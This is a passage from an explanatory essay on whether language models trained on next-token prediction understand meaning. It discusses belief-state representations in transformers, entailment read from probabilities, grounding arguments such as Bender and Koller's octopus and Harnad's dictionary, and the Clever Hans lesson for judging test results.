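| 1, then 1 | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| 1, then 0 | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.505 | 0.553 |

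The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order, but the correct predictions differ. A system that only counted 1s would make the same prediction for both, so its loss would be higher than necessary. To predict perfectly, a system needs something inside it that changes whenever the probability of A changes. It needn't store the probability itself, since the odds of A to B would work just as well.

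### What an ideal predictor has to keep apart

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) proves a general version of this. It groups histories, meaning everything printed so far, so that two histories belong together only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Any other set of internal states that predicts the whole future equally well may divide these groups further, but it can't put histories from different groups in the same state, except for histories that have no chance of occurring.

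A system may have to remember something that doesn't affect its next prediction. Suppose a source prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Whatever the first bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a system that forgets the first bit can't predict the third. Training on the next token alone can therefore reward a model for keeping information it will need only later.

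The proof sets a minimum for what a perfect predictor must distinguish, but doesn't establish how it must do so. A system that stored every symbol and recalculated everything at each step would satisfy it. This matters for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, because they can look back over the whole text and don't need to condense it into a running summary. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary that predicts the future as well as the full history does, and proposes training a network to predict its own next hidden state so that it will form such summaries. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary next-token training also produces them.

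### Looking for beliefs inside transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer on strings from a source with three hidden states, and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the source's state after each string. Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points for this source form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

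The researchers then fitted a linear formula to turn the 64 numbers in the network's last layer into the corresponding point in the triangle. The resulting points closely matched the fractal. A formula fitted on a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the points collapsed into the centre, so the formula wasn't just producing a fractal from arbitrary numbers.

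For this source, however, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so a network that represented nothing else would give the same picture. So the researchers also used the source that prints two random bits and a third that depends on them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, distances between the network's internal states matched distances between ideal beliefs with a score of 0.95, and distances between next-token predictions with a score of only 0.31. This network spread the information over several layers, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) says that researchers have found the same patterns in recurrent networks, which do have to carry a running summary.

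Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network used these beliefs to make its predictions. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the random-bit task perfectly without representing beliefs in this linear form, so perfect prediction doesn't require that form, even though training produced it. They add that ordinary language would involve far more hidden states than a network has room to represent separately, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs and might lose some of them.

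In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in six open language models trained on ordinary data. They gave each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 sources with hidden states, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, a linear formula could recover the ideal beliefs from the models' internal states, with fits between 0.83 and 0.99 out of 1.

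They also replaced the part of the model's internal state that seemed to carry the belief with the values for a different belief, and the model's prediction moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not produce this shift. This result is better evidence than the formula alone because it shows that the model's output depends on that part of its internal state.

A short memory could still explain some of the results. The most closely studied model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. For most sources, but not all, the models' internal states contained more information than a one-letter memory could explain. Balcells and colleagues had also picked sources that the models predicted well. They don't know whether the part of a belief that doesn't affect the next-letter prediction affects later ones.

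### From hidden states to the world

These experiments support a modest version of Sutskever's argument, that a network trained only to predict can learn to represent the hidden cause of its input and use that representation. But tracking a hidden cause isn't enough for understanding. Tracking the two-state machine takes only one number and a few lines of arithmetic, and few people would say that a program doing this understood anything. Sutskever's argument is persuasive because the hidden causes of ordinary text include things like a murderer's plan or a professor's knowledge of physics.

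In *How far can next-token prediction take us?*, Bill Benzon objects that text reflects what people think about the world, which is not the same as the world itself. People who believe the Earth is flat also write text, and a good predictor has to continue it as they would. He thinks prediction can at best recover the models in people's heads.

What people write can differ from what is true, but they often write something because it is true. The next line of a harbour's tide records depends on the tide, so an ideal predictor of such records would need something that works like a model of the tides. Pietsch suggests how a network could find such structure. It is trained on vast numbers of passages that differ in some words and not in others, and it learns which differences change what follows, much as an experimenter learns by varying one condition at a time. He adds that the resulting structure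 represents relationships in the world only if the training text is well chosen. Whether a system that models the tides this way knows what the word "tide" means is a separate question.

### Why a shortcut can survive

The arguments about perfect prediction apply to an ideal predictor, and no real model is one. Training improves a real model wherever doing so lowers its average loss, and the murderer's name contributes very little to that average.

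Suppose the novel has five suspects and the model gives the right name a probability of 0.2. If it learned to follow the clues, it could give the name 0.9. This would lower the loss on that one prediction by log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.2), or about 2.2 bits. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is about 0.00002 bits per token. Suppose the novel also has 5,000 commas, and the model raises the probability it gives each one from 0.50 to 0.51. This lowers the total loss by about 143 bits, or 66 times as much.

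Defenders of Sutskever can reply that keeping track of who knows what also helps a model predict conversations, letters and quarrels, in this novel and in millions of other texts. And once a model predicts commas as well as anyone could, any further improvement has to come from something harder. Williamson describes a pattern, known as a scaling law, in which the loss falls predictably towards its minimum as developers add parameters and training text. But the loss is an average, so its fall doesn't show which abilities produced it.

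A model can also get much of the reward from simple rules. Suppose that in six novels out of ten, the murderer is the guest who seems least suspicious. A model that has learned this gives that guest 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. It saves 1.6 of the 2.2 bits in a novel that follows the convention, without using any clues, and loses 1 bit in a novel that breaks it. A model that remembers a review naming the murderer does even better.

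The two-state machine shows the same thing. Here is the lowest average surprise that a predictor can reach with a limited memory:

| What the predictor remembers | Average surprise, in bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.993 |
| The last symbol | 0.963 |
| The last two symbols | 0.952 |
| The last three symbols | 0.947 |

Tracking the full belief about the hidden state lowers the figure only slightly further, so a predictor that looks at three symbols and keeps no running estimate of that state does nearly as well as the ideal one. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that their result holds only for the hardest task, predicting futures of every length. A system that only has to predict a short stretch can merge histories whose predicted futures differ only after that stretch, so it can be simpler.

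Rewarding correct results changes what training favors. Suppose developers give a model the whole novel except for the last page, ask who did it, and reward only the right name, so that predicting commas no longer counts. A model that names the murderer 20% of the time gets an average reward of 0.2. One that uses the convention about the least suspicious guest gets 0.6, and one that follows the clues gets 0.9. Following the clues therefore adds 0.3 to the average reward over using the convention, though it hardly affected the average loss.

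However, this training also rewards any other way of getting the right name, including remembering it from a review. Developers can use it only where they can check the answer. Since a post-trained model no longer simply estimates what people would write, Sutskever's argument applies mainly to what the model learned before this training.

### Reading entailment from probabilities

We can ask what a predictor's probabilities reveal about meaning, instead of what the predictor must have inside it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) study entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round.

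Their simplest proof assumes speakers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe to be true. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

P(x followed by y) = P(x followed by x).

Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and there are only three sentences: "no cats", "a cat" and "at least two cats". Each speaker knows the number and says two sentences. A speaker who knows of two cats is equally likely to say "a cat" or "at least two cats" each time, and no other speaker says "at least two cats". The probability of "at least two cats" and then "a cat" is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The probability of "at least two cats" twice is the same, so the equation holds, as it should. It fails in the other direction. The probability of "a cat" twice is 5/12, since a speaker who knows of one cat can say nothing else, but the probability of "a cat" and then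 "at least two cats" is only 1/12.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random, so the second proof uses a more realistic speaker, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. This speaker tries to be informative and brief, and gains nothing by repeating what the listener already knows. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

P(x, then y) ÷ P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) ÷ P(y, then stop).

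In other words, saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. Someone who had the exact probabilities could use this equation to tell whether one sentence entails another, without knowing what any of the words meant.

The result depends on two strong assumptions, that the speakers never waste words and that the model's probabilities are perfect. The paper estimates that simply counting sentences in a text collection would work for four-word sentences if the collection held about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A model would have to fill this gap by estimating the probabilities of sentences it had never seen.

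Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2. On general collections of sentence pairs, the models' probabilities could be used to tell whether one sentence entailed the other, consistently better than chance, and models that predicted text better usually gave more accurate results. But the test worked only when its direction was reversed. The theory predicts that people avoid a sentence that the previous one entails, whereas the models assigned such sentences higher probabilities. Pairs whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" were an exception and fitted the original theory better.

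The researchers think the theory's assumption about speakers is at fault. In six collections of real text, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, but the theory predicts fewer than one in ten thousand. People repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something.

The reversed test therefore shows that the models' probabilities carry some information about entailment, but the proof can't explain why. A model might assign a higher probability to an entailed sentence partly because it reuses words from the sentence before. Even a perfect result would show only that the probabilities contain information about entailment, not that the model works out entailment to produce them.

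### Understanding as coherent probabilities

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Dragonevskiy (2026) proposes to define understanding by how well a model's probabilities fit together. The idea comes from betting. Suppose the model's probability for a claim is the price at which it buys a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. If the model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, a trader can sell it both tickets for 1.3. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the trader gains 0.3 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

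By this definition, a model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader who combines at most k logically related claims can guarantee a profit above ε. A larger k and a smaller ε mean more understanding. Since checking all the logical relations among many claims quickly becomes impractical, Dragonevskiy argues that no person or machine can understand completely, so we should speak only of degrees of understanding.

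The price must also stay the same when someone asks the same question in a different way. Suppose two authors have written equally often about a remedy. One always says it works and writes formally 80% of the time, while the other always says it doesn't and writes informally 80% of the time. A perfect predictor uses the style to guess who is writing, so it gives "it works" a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. If these probabilities are used as prices, a trader can buy a ticket at 0.2, sell one at 0.8 and gain 0.6 whether or not the remedy works.

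This is a problem for Sutskever. The model gives incoherent answers because it predicts the two authors so well, and more text from them would not help. Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about who is writing, but points out that a user's choice of style is not evidence about the remedy. He concludes that developers have to train separately for consistency across contexts.

However, incoherent answers don't necessarily mean a lack of understanding. A novelist who writes dialogue for both a believer and a doubter would also lose money if we treated every line as her own bet. A system that predicts two authors who disagree might likewise represent their disagreement well but have no settled view of its own.

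Dragonevskiy measured four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When all the questions had the same format, the typical guaranteed profit was close to zero. Across two formats, the profit averaged 0.15 per ticket for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but not about which of two mountains is higher. Some of its apparent coherence came from extreme confidence, which can satisfy several of the tests without showing any knowledge.

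The definition does not require answers to be true. Someone who consistently believes that the Earth is flat gives the trader no inconsistency to exploit, and neither does a model that answers 0.5 to every question. When Dragonevskiy trained a model for coherence without also rewarding it for accurate probabilities on these claims, half of the runs drifted towards either answering 0.5 or giving confident answers that were consistent with each other but not with the facts. The definition also depends only on answers, so a table that stored coherent probabilities for every claim would count as understanding them, and Block's objection applies again. Finally, the definition covers only how claims bear on one another, so Dragonevskiy says that anyone who thinks understanding includes a connection between words and the world should take it to describe only the inferential part of understanding.

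## Whether a system trained on text can grasp what words mean

Critics of language models often say that text can't provide a connection between words and the world. To judge this claim, we need to know what people have when they understand an ordinary question. Suppose Ana walks into the kitchen and asks her brother, "Is the soup still hot?" If he understands her, he knows roughly the following:

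| What he knows | In this case | What text offers |
|---|---|---|
| What the words refer to | "Soup" stands for a kind of food, and "the soup" for what is in this pot | Many descriptions of soup, but usually none of this pot |
| What would make an answer true | "Yes" is true if the soup is above a certain temperature | Sentences that connect "hot" with steam, burnt tongues and degrees |
| How the claim bears on other claims | If the soup is still hot, it was hot earlier, and nobody needs to reheat it | Countless examples of people drawing such conclusions |
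| What the speaker wants | Ana may want to eat, or may be worried about a child near the stove | Many conversations in which people explain what they wanted |

Text is good evidence of how claims bear on one another, and the probabilities of real models already partly reflect which sentences follow from which. Text also provides a lot of evidence about what people want when they ask things, though Ana's brother may need to see the child to know what she is worried about.

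A person can understand a question without knowing the answer. If Ana phones a man at work and asks whether the soup is hot, he can't see the pot, but he knows what someone would have to check. So a language model's lack of access to the kitchen doesn't show that it fails to understand her question. It is harder to tell whether the model has any grasp of what "soup" and "hot" stand for.

### The octopus on the cable

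In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form, such as a string of letters, and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intention is about something outside language, as when Ana uses her string of letters to find out about a pot of food. Text contains the forms but not the intentions, so a system trained only on text has access to just one side of the relation.

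"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands. They send each other messages through an underwater cable, using telegraphs left by earlier visitors. A highly intelligent deep-sea octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will reply to A, and it notices that certain words appear in similar contexts. But if it were shown a coconut and a mango, it couldn't tell which word referred to which fruit.

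O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It can manage small talk. If A asked whether B's soup was still hot, O could reply "Just about", as B might have done. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B gets on with it. O can't try the design because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It sends praise, because B used to praise A's inventions. A may accept this, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Later, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. O has no idea what to suggest. Bender and Koller say that this failure would expose O, if A survived to notice it.

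*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that, under Bender and Koller's definition, a system that deals only with forms fails to understand *by definition*. Their octopus story therefore illustrates the definition rather than supporting it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that the octopus, which joins a conversation out of loneliness, must already have some concept of communication and want to take part in it.

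The bear example also doesn't reliably show what language models will get wrong. O has seen only the messages of two islanders, while a language model has learned from many accounts of people who met bears. Current assistants can give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because O could give good advice and still be unable to recognise a bear. But it does mean that their argument depends on their definition of meaning rather than on O's failure in the example. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what O can represent. They grant that O carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what people will say about it. But the story leaves open whether anything inside O mirrors the catapult's structure or affects O's predictions.

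### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), raised a similar worry that doesn't depend on speakers' intentions. He asked how a computer's symbols could have meaning for the system itself and not only for the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

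Harnad built on Searle's Chinese room, but Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad's argument is narrower. Searle doubts that any program could understand, whereas Harnad asks how symbols get their meaning and thinks that problem can be solved.

Suppose a tiny English dictionary defines "soup" as "hot liquid food", "hot" as "not cold" and "cold" as "not hot", and a reader already knows "liquid" and "food". If she has also learnt the word "hot" from burning her fingers, she can work out "cold" and "soup". If she knows neither "hot" nor "cold", she can't learn them from the dictionary, because each is defined only by the other. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves more generally that nobody can learn an entire dictionary from its own definitions.

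We can also ask how many words a learner would need to get from outside the dictionary. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) describes a procedure that removes every word a reader could learn from the remaining words through definitions. In the tiny dictionary, it removes "soup" and keeps "hot" and "cold". In real dictionaries, it keeps about 10% of the words. These words are more concrete than the rest, and people learn them at a younger age. A reader needn't know all of them, since she could learn "cold" from "hot" or "hot" from "cold", but finding the smallest sufficient set for a whole dictionary is a very hard computing problem.

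Harnad's solution is to connect a basic set of words to perception. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that the senses first produce a picture-like representation of an object and then reduce it to the features that identify its category. The names of these categories are grounded, and people can combine them to learn other words. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

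In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) applies this to ChatGPT. He argues that words can ground other words indirectly, but only if some words connect directly to what the learner has seen and done. This requirement applies to words such as "soup" and "hot", not to words such as "the", whose use formal rules can describe. ChatGPT has no directly grounded words, so he concludes that it doesn't understand, although he admits that nobody can fully explain how it does so well without them. For Harnad, understanding also involves a feeling of understanding, so grounding might not be enough.

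Many people still accept his basic point. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for example, treats text as ungrounded because words are themselves symbols. But a model's training text is quite different from a dictionary, because it contains recipes, complaints about cold soup and warnings about burnt tongues, which people wrote because of what happened to them. Could enough text of this kind make up for a model's lack of contact with the things the text describes?

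### What the 2021 proof establishes

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines this question for programming languages. Bender and Koller had argued that a system that saw only the code of programs, and never their output, would struggle to learn what programs do. One reply is that programmers write assertions, lines that check whether two expressions have the same value. Since programmers mostly write checks that pass, a learner that often sees x set to 3 and then a check that x equals 3 could work out what setting a variable does.

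Merrill and colleagues give their imaginary learner far better evidence than any real model gets. The learner can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives the correct answer. After a finite number of queries, it must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, takes two representations and a context and outputs whether the expressions have the same value there. The learner succeeds only if this program is right in every context.

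This is possible if an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then represents the expression by that string's position. "2+2" and "4" get the same number, while "5" gets a different one.

The learner can fail when values depend on context. Suppose that each program tests whether some number n is less than a secret M, which has the same value in every program and may be any whole number or infinity. The proof goes roughly as follows:

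1. If M is infinite, every test that the learner asks about is true.
2. The learner has to stop somewhere. Say the largest n it asked about was 1,000.
3. If M had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and produced the same representations.
4. For n = 1,001, the test is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. The second program receives the same representations either way, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

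Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold. The proof depends on M having infinitely many possible values and on a standard that allows no errors. If no program used a number above a million, the learner could find out what it needed with about twenty questions, each halving the remaining range.

It is also unclear whether being able to see and act on the world would help. Someone who watched the programs run would face the same problem, because no finite number of tests can distinguish an infinite M from a very large one. Somebody would have to tell her M. So the proof supports a claim about limited evidence better than a claim about text in particular.

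Ordinary language is also harder than this model, in which the surrounding text fixes what an expression stands for. What "the soup" stands for in Ana's question depends on the kitchen. Even a learner that knew exactly which expressions were equal might not know what any of them referred to.

### Meaning as a role in a network

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role, or how it relates to other concepts, and that meaning doesn't depend mainly on reference. We understand "perpetual motion machine", for instance, although none exist. The role of "hot" includes being the opposite of "cold", coming in degrees and explaining why someone blows on a spoonful of soup. A model could learn many such relations from text. They add that we can't determine whether a model has a concept by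 looking at its training data and objective, and that we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, a model trained only on text. Patel and Pavlick showed it grids of 0s with a single 1 and gave it a few examples that labelled the position of the 1. Even when the examples covered only north and east, the model could name positions in the south and west. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole scheme. In a similar test, they paired the names of reds with the numbers computers use to produce them, and the model could then match blues to the right numbers. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how directions relate to each other and how colours do.

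Different things can have the same structure. Cold, cool, warm and hot form a scale, but so do silent, quiet, loud and deafening. Someone who knew only the order of the words couldn't tell which scale was about temperature. Adding further relations, such as the fact that hot things melt ice, only connects words to more words. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what an internal state refers to, and suggest combining it with other conditions.

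In Patel and Pavlick's tests, a few labelled examples were enough to connect a whole set of words with grids or colour codes. The connection that text leaves out therefore looks smaller than Harnad's dictionary example suggests, though reference still requires it. Defenders of conceptual roles can reply that reference is only part of meaning, and that a model whose concepts have the right roles understands a good deal without it. They don't need to claim that the model intends to communicate anything, because a concept's role depends on how it works in the system's own thinking.

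### Reference inherited from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that the words language models produce may refer to things. They draw on a philosophical tradition that holds that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on other speakers. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. Saul Kripke likewise argued that we can refer to people who died long ago because their names have come down to us through a chain of speakers.

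People ate soup, talked about it and wrote about it, and a model learned the word "soup" from what they wrote. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's word to refer to soup, even though the model has never encountered any. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about internal states, since cats cause people to write about cats, and that text affects the model. They add that the causal connection can also run through a common cause. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

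But a parrot that says "soup" also got the word from people who were talking about soup. Kripke also required that a speaker *intend* to use a name for the same thing as the people she learned it from. Someone who likes the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. With this requirement, the reply works only if the model has at least one intention, and critics can deny that it has any.

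Defenders can weaken the requirement that a speaker intend to use a word as others do. A small child who asks for soup probably hasn't planned to use the word as her parents do. She picks it up, uses it roughly as they do and adjusts when they correct her. If that is enough for her word to refer to soup, a model's words might also refer without a separate intention to defer to anyone. But the weaker the requirement, the less we can infer about understanding from reference. The word "soup" on a recipe card refers to soup, though the card understands nothing. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms even though he knew very little about them.

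### Functions fixed by training

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. A representation may be connected to the thing it stands for, to perception and movement, to other representations, to what speakers take for granted in a conversation, or to a store of knowledge. They think Harnad's problem is about the connection to the thing represented, and argue that training can create it.

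The idea comes from theories that explain representation in terms of biological function. In a toad's visual system, certain states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection kept them because toads that had them caught more flies. Those states therefore have a function, and they can fail at it, for example by responding to a bit of dirt blowing past. In this sense, a state can be right or wrong about the world even if the toad doesn't intend to represent anything.

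Training likewise keeps whatever lowers the loss, so a state inside a network may have the function of tracking something if tracking it helped lower the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that mutations are random while training steers each change towards a lower loss, but they don't think this difference affects the argument.

It is hard to say which function a state has. Suppose a state inside a model responds to descriptions of hot soup. Its function might be to track hot soup, or only to track how people write about hot soup. Next-token prediction seems to favour the second description, because a model can predict text well by repeating a common mistake. This may be why Coelho Mollo and Millière make their claim particularly for models trained further on human ratings. If a rater marks down an answer for saying that soup stays hot for a day on the counter, training favours states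 that track how soup cools.

A critic can reply that the rater rewards what she believes about soup, so the model learns to track her beliefs rather than the facts. This objection is weaker when a program checks the answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about the world. They take no position on whether models understand language, and they doubt that having such states would be enough for understanding.

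### Language as the sum of its texts

If linguistic meaning consists only of relations among words, a model that has mastered those relations has everything it needs to grasp what words mean. Borchmann (2025) comes close to this view in *Language Models Model Language*. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write, and thought that the frequency of words and patterns was its main organising principle. Borchmann argues that using "justice" correctly requires no intentions, only a mastery of how the word relates to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others.

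"Justice" is a favourable example because nobody can point at justice, but Mańczak himself made an exception for words like "hot". He argued that the meanings of some words have to be self-evident, just as mathematical proofs need axioms, because otherwise definitions would be circular. Harnad reached a very similar conclusion from dictionaries. Borchmann also considers it irrelevant whether a model's mastery of language amounts to human-like understanding, so his argument is better evidence that these systems model language well than that they understand Ana.

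*The Singleton Fallacy* divides the question according to what "understanding" means. Text is enough if understanding means knowing the structure of a language, but if it includes acting in the world, a system also needs motor skills and a way to connect them with words. Ana's brother can tell her what follows if the soup is hot, and he can also dip in a spoon. But being able to dip in a spoon can't be necessary for understanding a question about the soup, since a paralysed man can understand it just as well.

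### What images, tools and action add

Many current models also take in pictures, sound or video, so arguments about systems that learn only from text don't apply to them directly. A model trained on captioned pictures can represent a photograph of soup and the words "a bowl of soup" by similar lists of numbers, so soup affects it through photographs as well as through what people write. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A photograph shows steam but not heat, and a model could match pictures of steam with the word "hot" merely because the two often occur together, as in Shanahan's example of the dog and the kennel.

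*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that text may already contain much of what images would add. It reports that a simple linear formula can closely match the representations of a model trained on text with those of a separate model trained on images. It applies this result to a version of Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment in which the octopus is an expert statistician, and concludes that statistical patterns in text can contain implicit grounding.

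The match suggests that the two models have learned a similar structure from different sources, as we would expect if soup and bread differ in ways that affect both photographs and conversations. But researchers usually find the formula using words and pictures that they have already paired, and the octopus has no such pairs. The result supports the claim that O would need very little help on land to recognise most of what the islanders talked about, but it doesn't show that O could do so unaided.

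A gap in experience can also affect a model's answers. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could say that this person would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. A 2025 study by Pi and colleagues traced many such errors to a poor grasp of what transparency implies, rather than to a failure to keep track of beliefs. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated that the person could see into the bag. So the model lacked knowledge that anyone who has seen a transparent bag has, but the researchers could supply it in a sentence.

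Tools can give a model current facts, and an agent can also use feedback to change how it acts, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose an agent can read a thermometer in Ana's kitchen. The agent reads 71°C and answers "yes". This answer depends on the soup's actual temperature, so if someone took the pot off the stove, later answers would change.

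A sceptic will say that "71" is just more text, and that the agent must already know how the number relates to heat. This objection is strong if the model reads the number without further training, because it then relies on whatever connection between "hot" and "71°C" it learned earlier. The objection is weaker if developers train the model on the results of its actions, so that it loses reward when it calls cold soup hot. On the view that training determines the functions of a model's states, those states could then have the function of tracking the soup's temperature.

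Harnad sets a higher standard: a robot that could do everything a person can do with words and with things, for as long as anyone cared to test it. He thinks Searle's argument wouldn't work against such a robot, because Searle can carry out a program himself but can't become a robot's sensors and limbs by following instructions. An agent that reads a thermometer falls far short of this standard, though it isn't obvious that understanding Ana requires meeting it.

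### Formal and functional competence

People easily take fluent language as a sign of the other abilities that usually come with it. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "Is the soup still hot?" is grammatical and "Soup the is hot still?" isn't. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think. Ana's brother uses it when he remembers that the pot came off the stove an hour ago and guesses that she is hungry.

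The distinction rests partly on evidence from the brain. Certain areas, usually on the left side, respond strongly when people read or listen to sentences, but very little when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people with global aphasia after a stroke have lost almost all ability to speak or understand speech, yet can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what someone else is thinking.

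This evidence shows that language and reasoning can work separately in people, so fluent sentences don't guarantee good thinking. It doesn't show that the two are separate in a language model, where the same training shapes a single network for both. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues judged the models of the time to be very good at formal competence but uneven at functional competence, and expected that improving functional competence might take specialised training or separate modules. Developers have since added such training, and Keller and Eisenmann report that models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Success in mathematics is evidence of reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that a model can keep track of the state of a kitchen or of what Ana wants.

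The aphasia cases also count against the view that meaning consists only of relations among words, at least for people. Someone who can no longer follow Ana's question may still blow on a spoonful of soup before tasting it. People attach the word "hot" to knowledge they can have without the word, whereas a text-only model gets whatever it knows about heat from the word and the words around it. Harnad thinks this difference in origin is why the model doesn't understand. Piantadosi and Hill think it matters only if it leaves the model with different relations among its concepts than people have, and finding that out requires examining the model itself.

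## When a correct answer is evidence of understanding

Most of the evidence about what a model understands comes from asking it questions, but a correct answer can come from understanding or from something else. German scientists in the early 1900s had to work out which of these explained a horse's correct answers.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, toured Germany with a horse called Clever Hans, who answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to tell the time, spell and do algebra (Poundstone, *Horse sense about AI*). Asked for the date of the Friday after Tuesday the eighth, he tapped eleven times. *The math-solving horse who fooled scientists still haunts AI research* (Toohey, 2026) reports that he got 89% of his mathematical answers right. In 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin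 zoo, found no trickery.

Hans could even answer when his owner was absent. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave at a 2025 AI conference, describes how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if he couldn't see the questioner's face. The questioner's expression changed slightly when Hans reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw the change. The questioners didn't do this on purpose, and Pfungst couldn't hide it from Hans even when he tried.

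Hans was skilled at reading faces, not at arithmetic. Testing him on another thousand sums wouldn't have revealed this, because the cue worked for every sum. Pfungst had to find a situation in which a horse that could add would still succeed but one that read faces would fail.

### How much a pass is worth

As in the case of the leaked answer key, a correct answer is weaker evidence the more often a system would give it without understanding. If we start with even odds that a system understands a subject, the same rule for updating the odds gives these results for three tests:

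| Pass rate with understanding | Pass rate without it | Probability of understanding after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

Systems that don't understand the subject usually pass the second test, so a pass is weak evidence of understanding, although a failure is still strong evidence against it. Half of the systems that do understand the subject fail the third test, perhaps because its format is confusing. Passing that test is still good evidence of understanding, but failing it is much weaker evidence against understanding than failing the first test.

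More tests help only if they don't share a weakness. Ten independent passes on tests like the second would raise even odds to about 99 to 1. But if one shortcut works on all ten tests, a system that uses it will pass them all, and ten passes are no stronger evidence than one. Hans's audiences saw many correct answers, but those answers all had the same cause.

Teachers have marked the exams of unprepared students for centuries, so we have a fair idea of how often people pass without understanding the subject. We have no such experience with language models.

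### Why exams work for people

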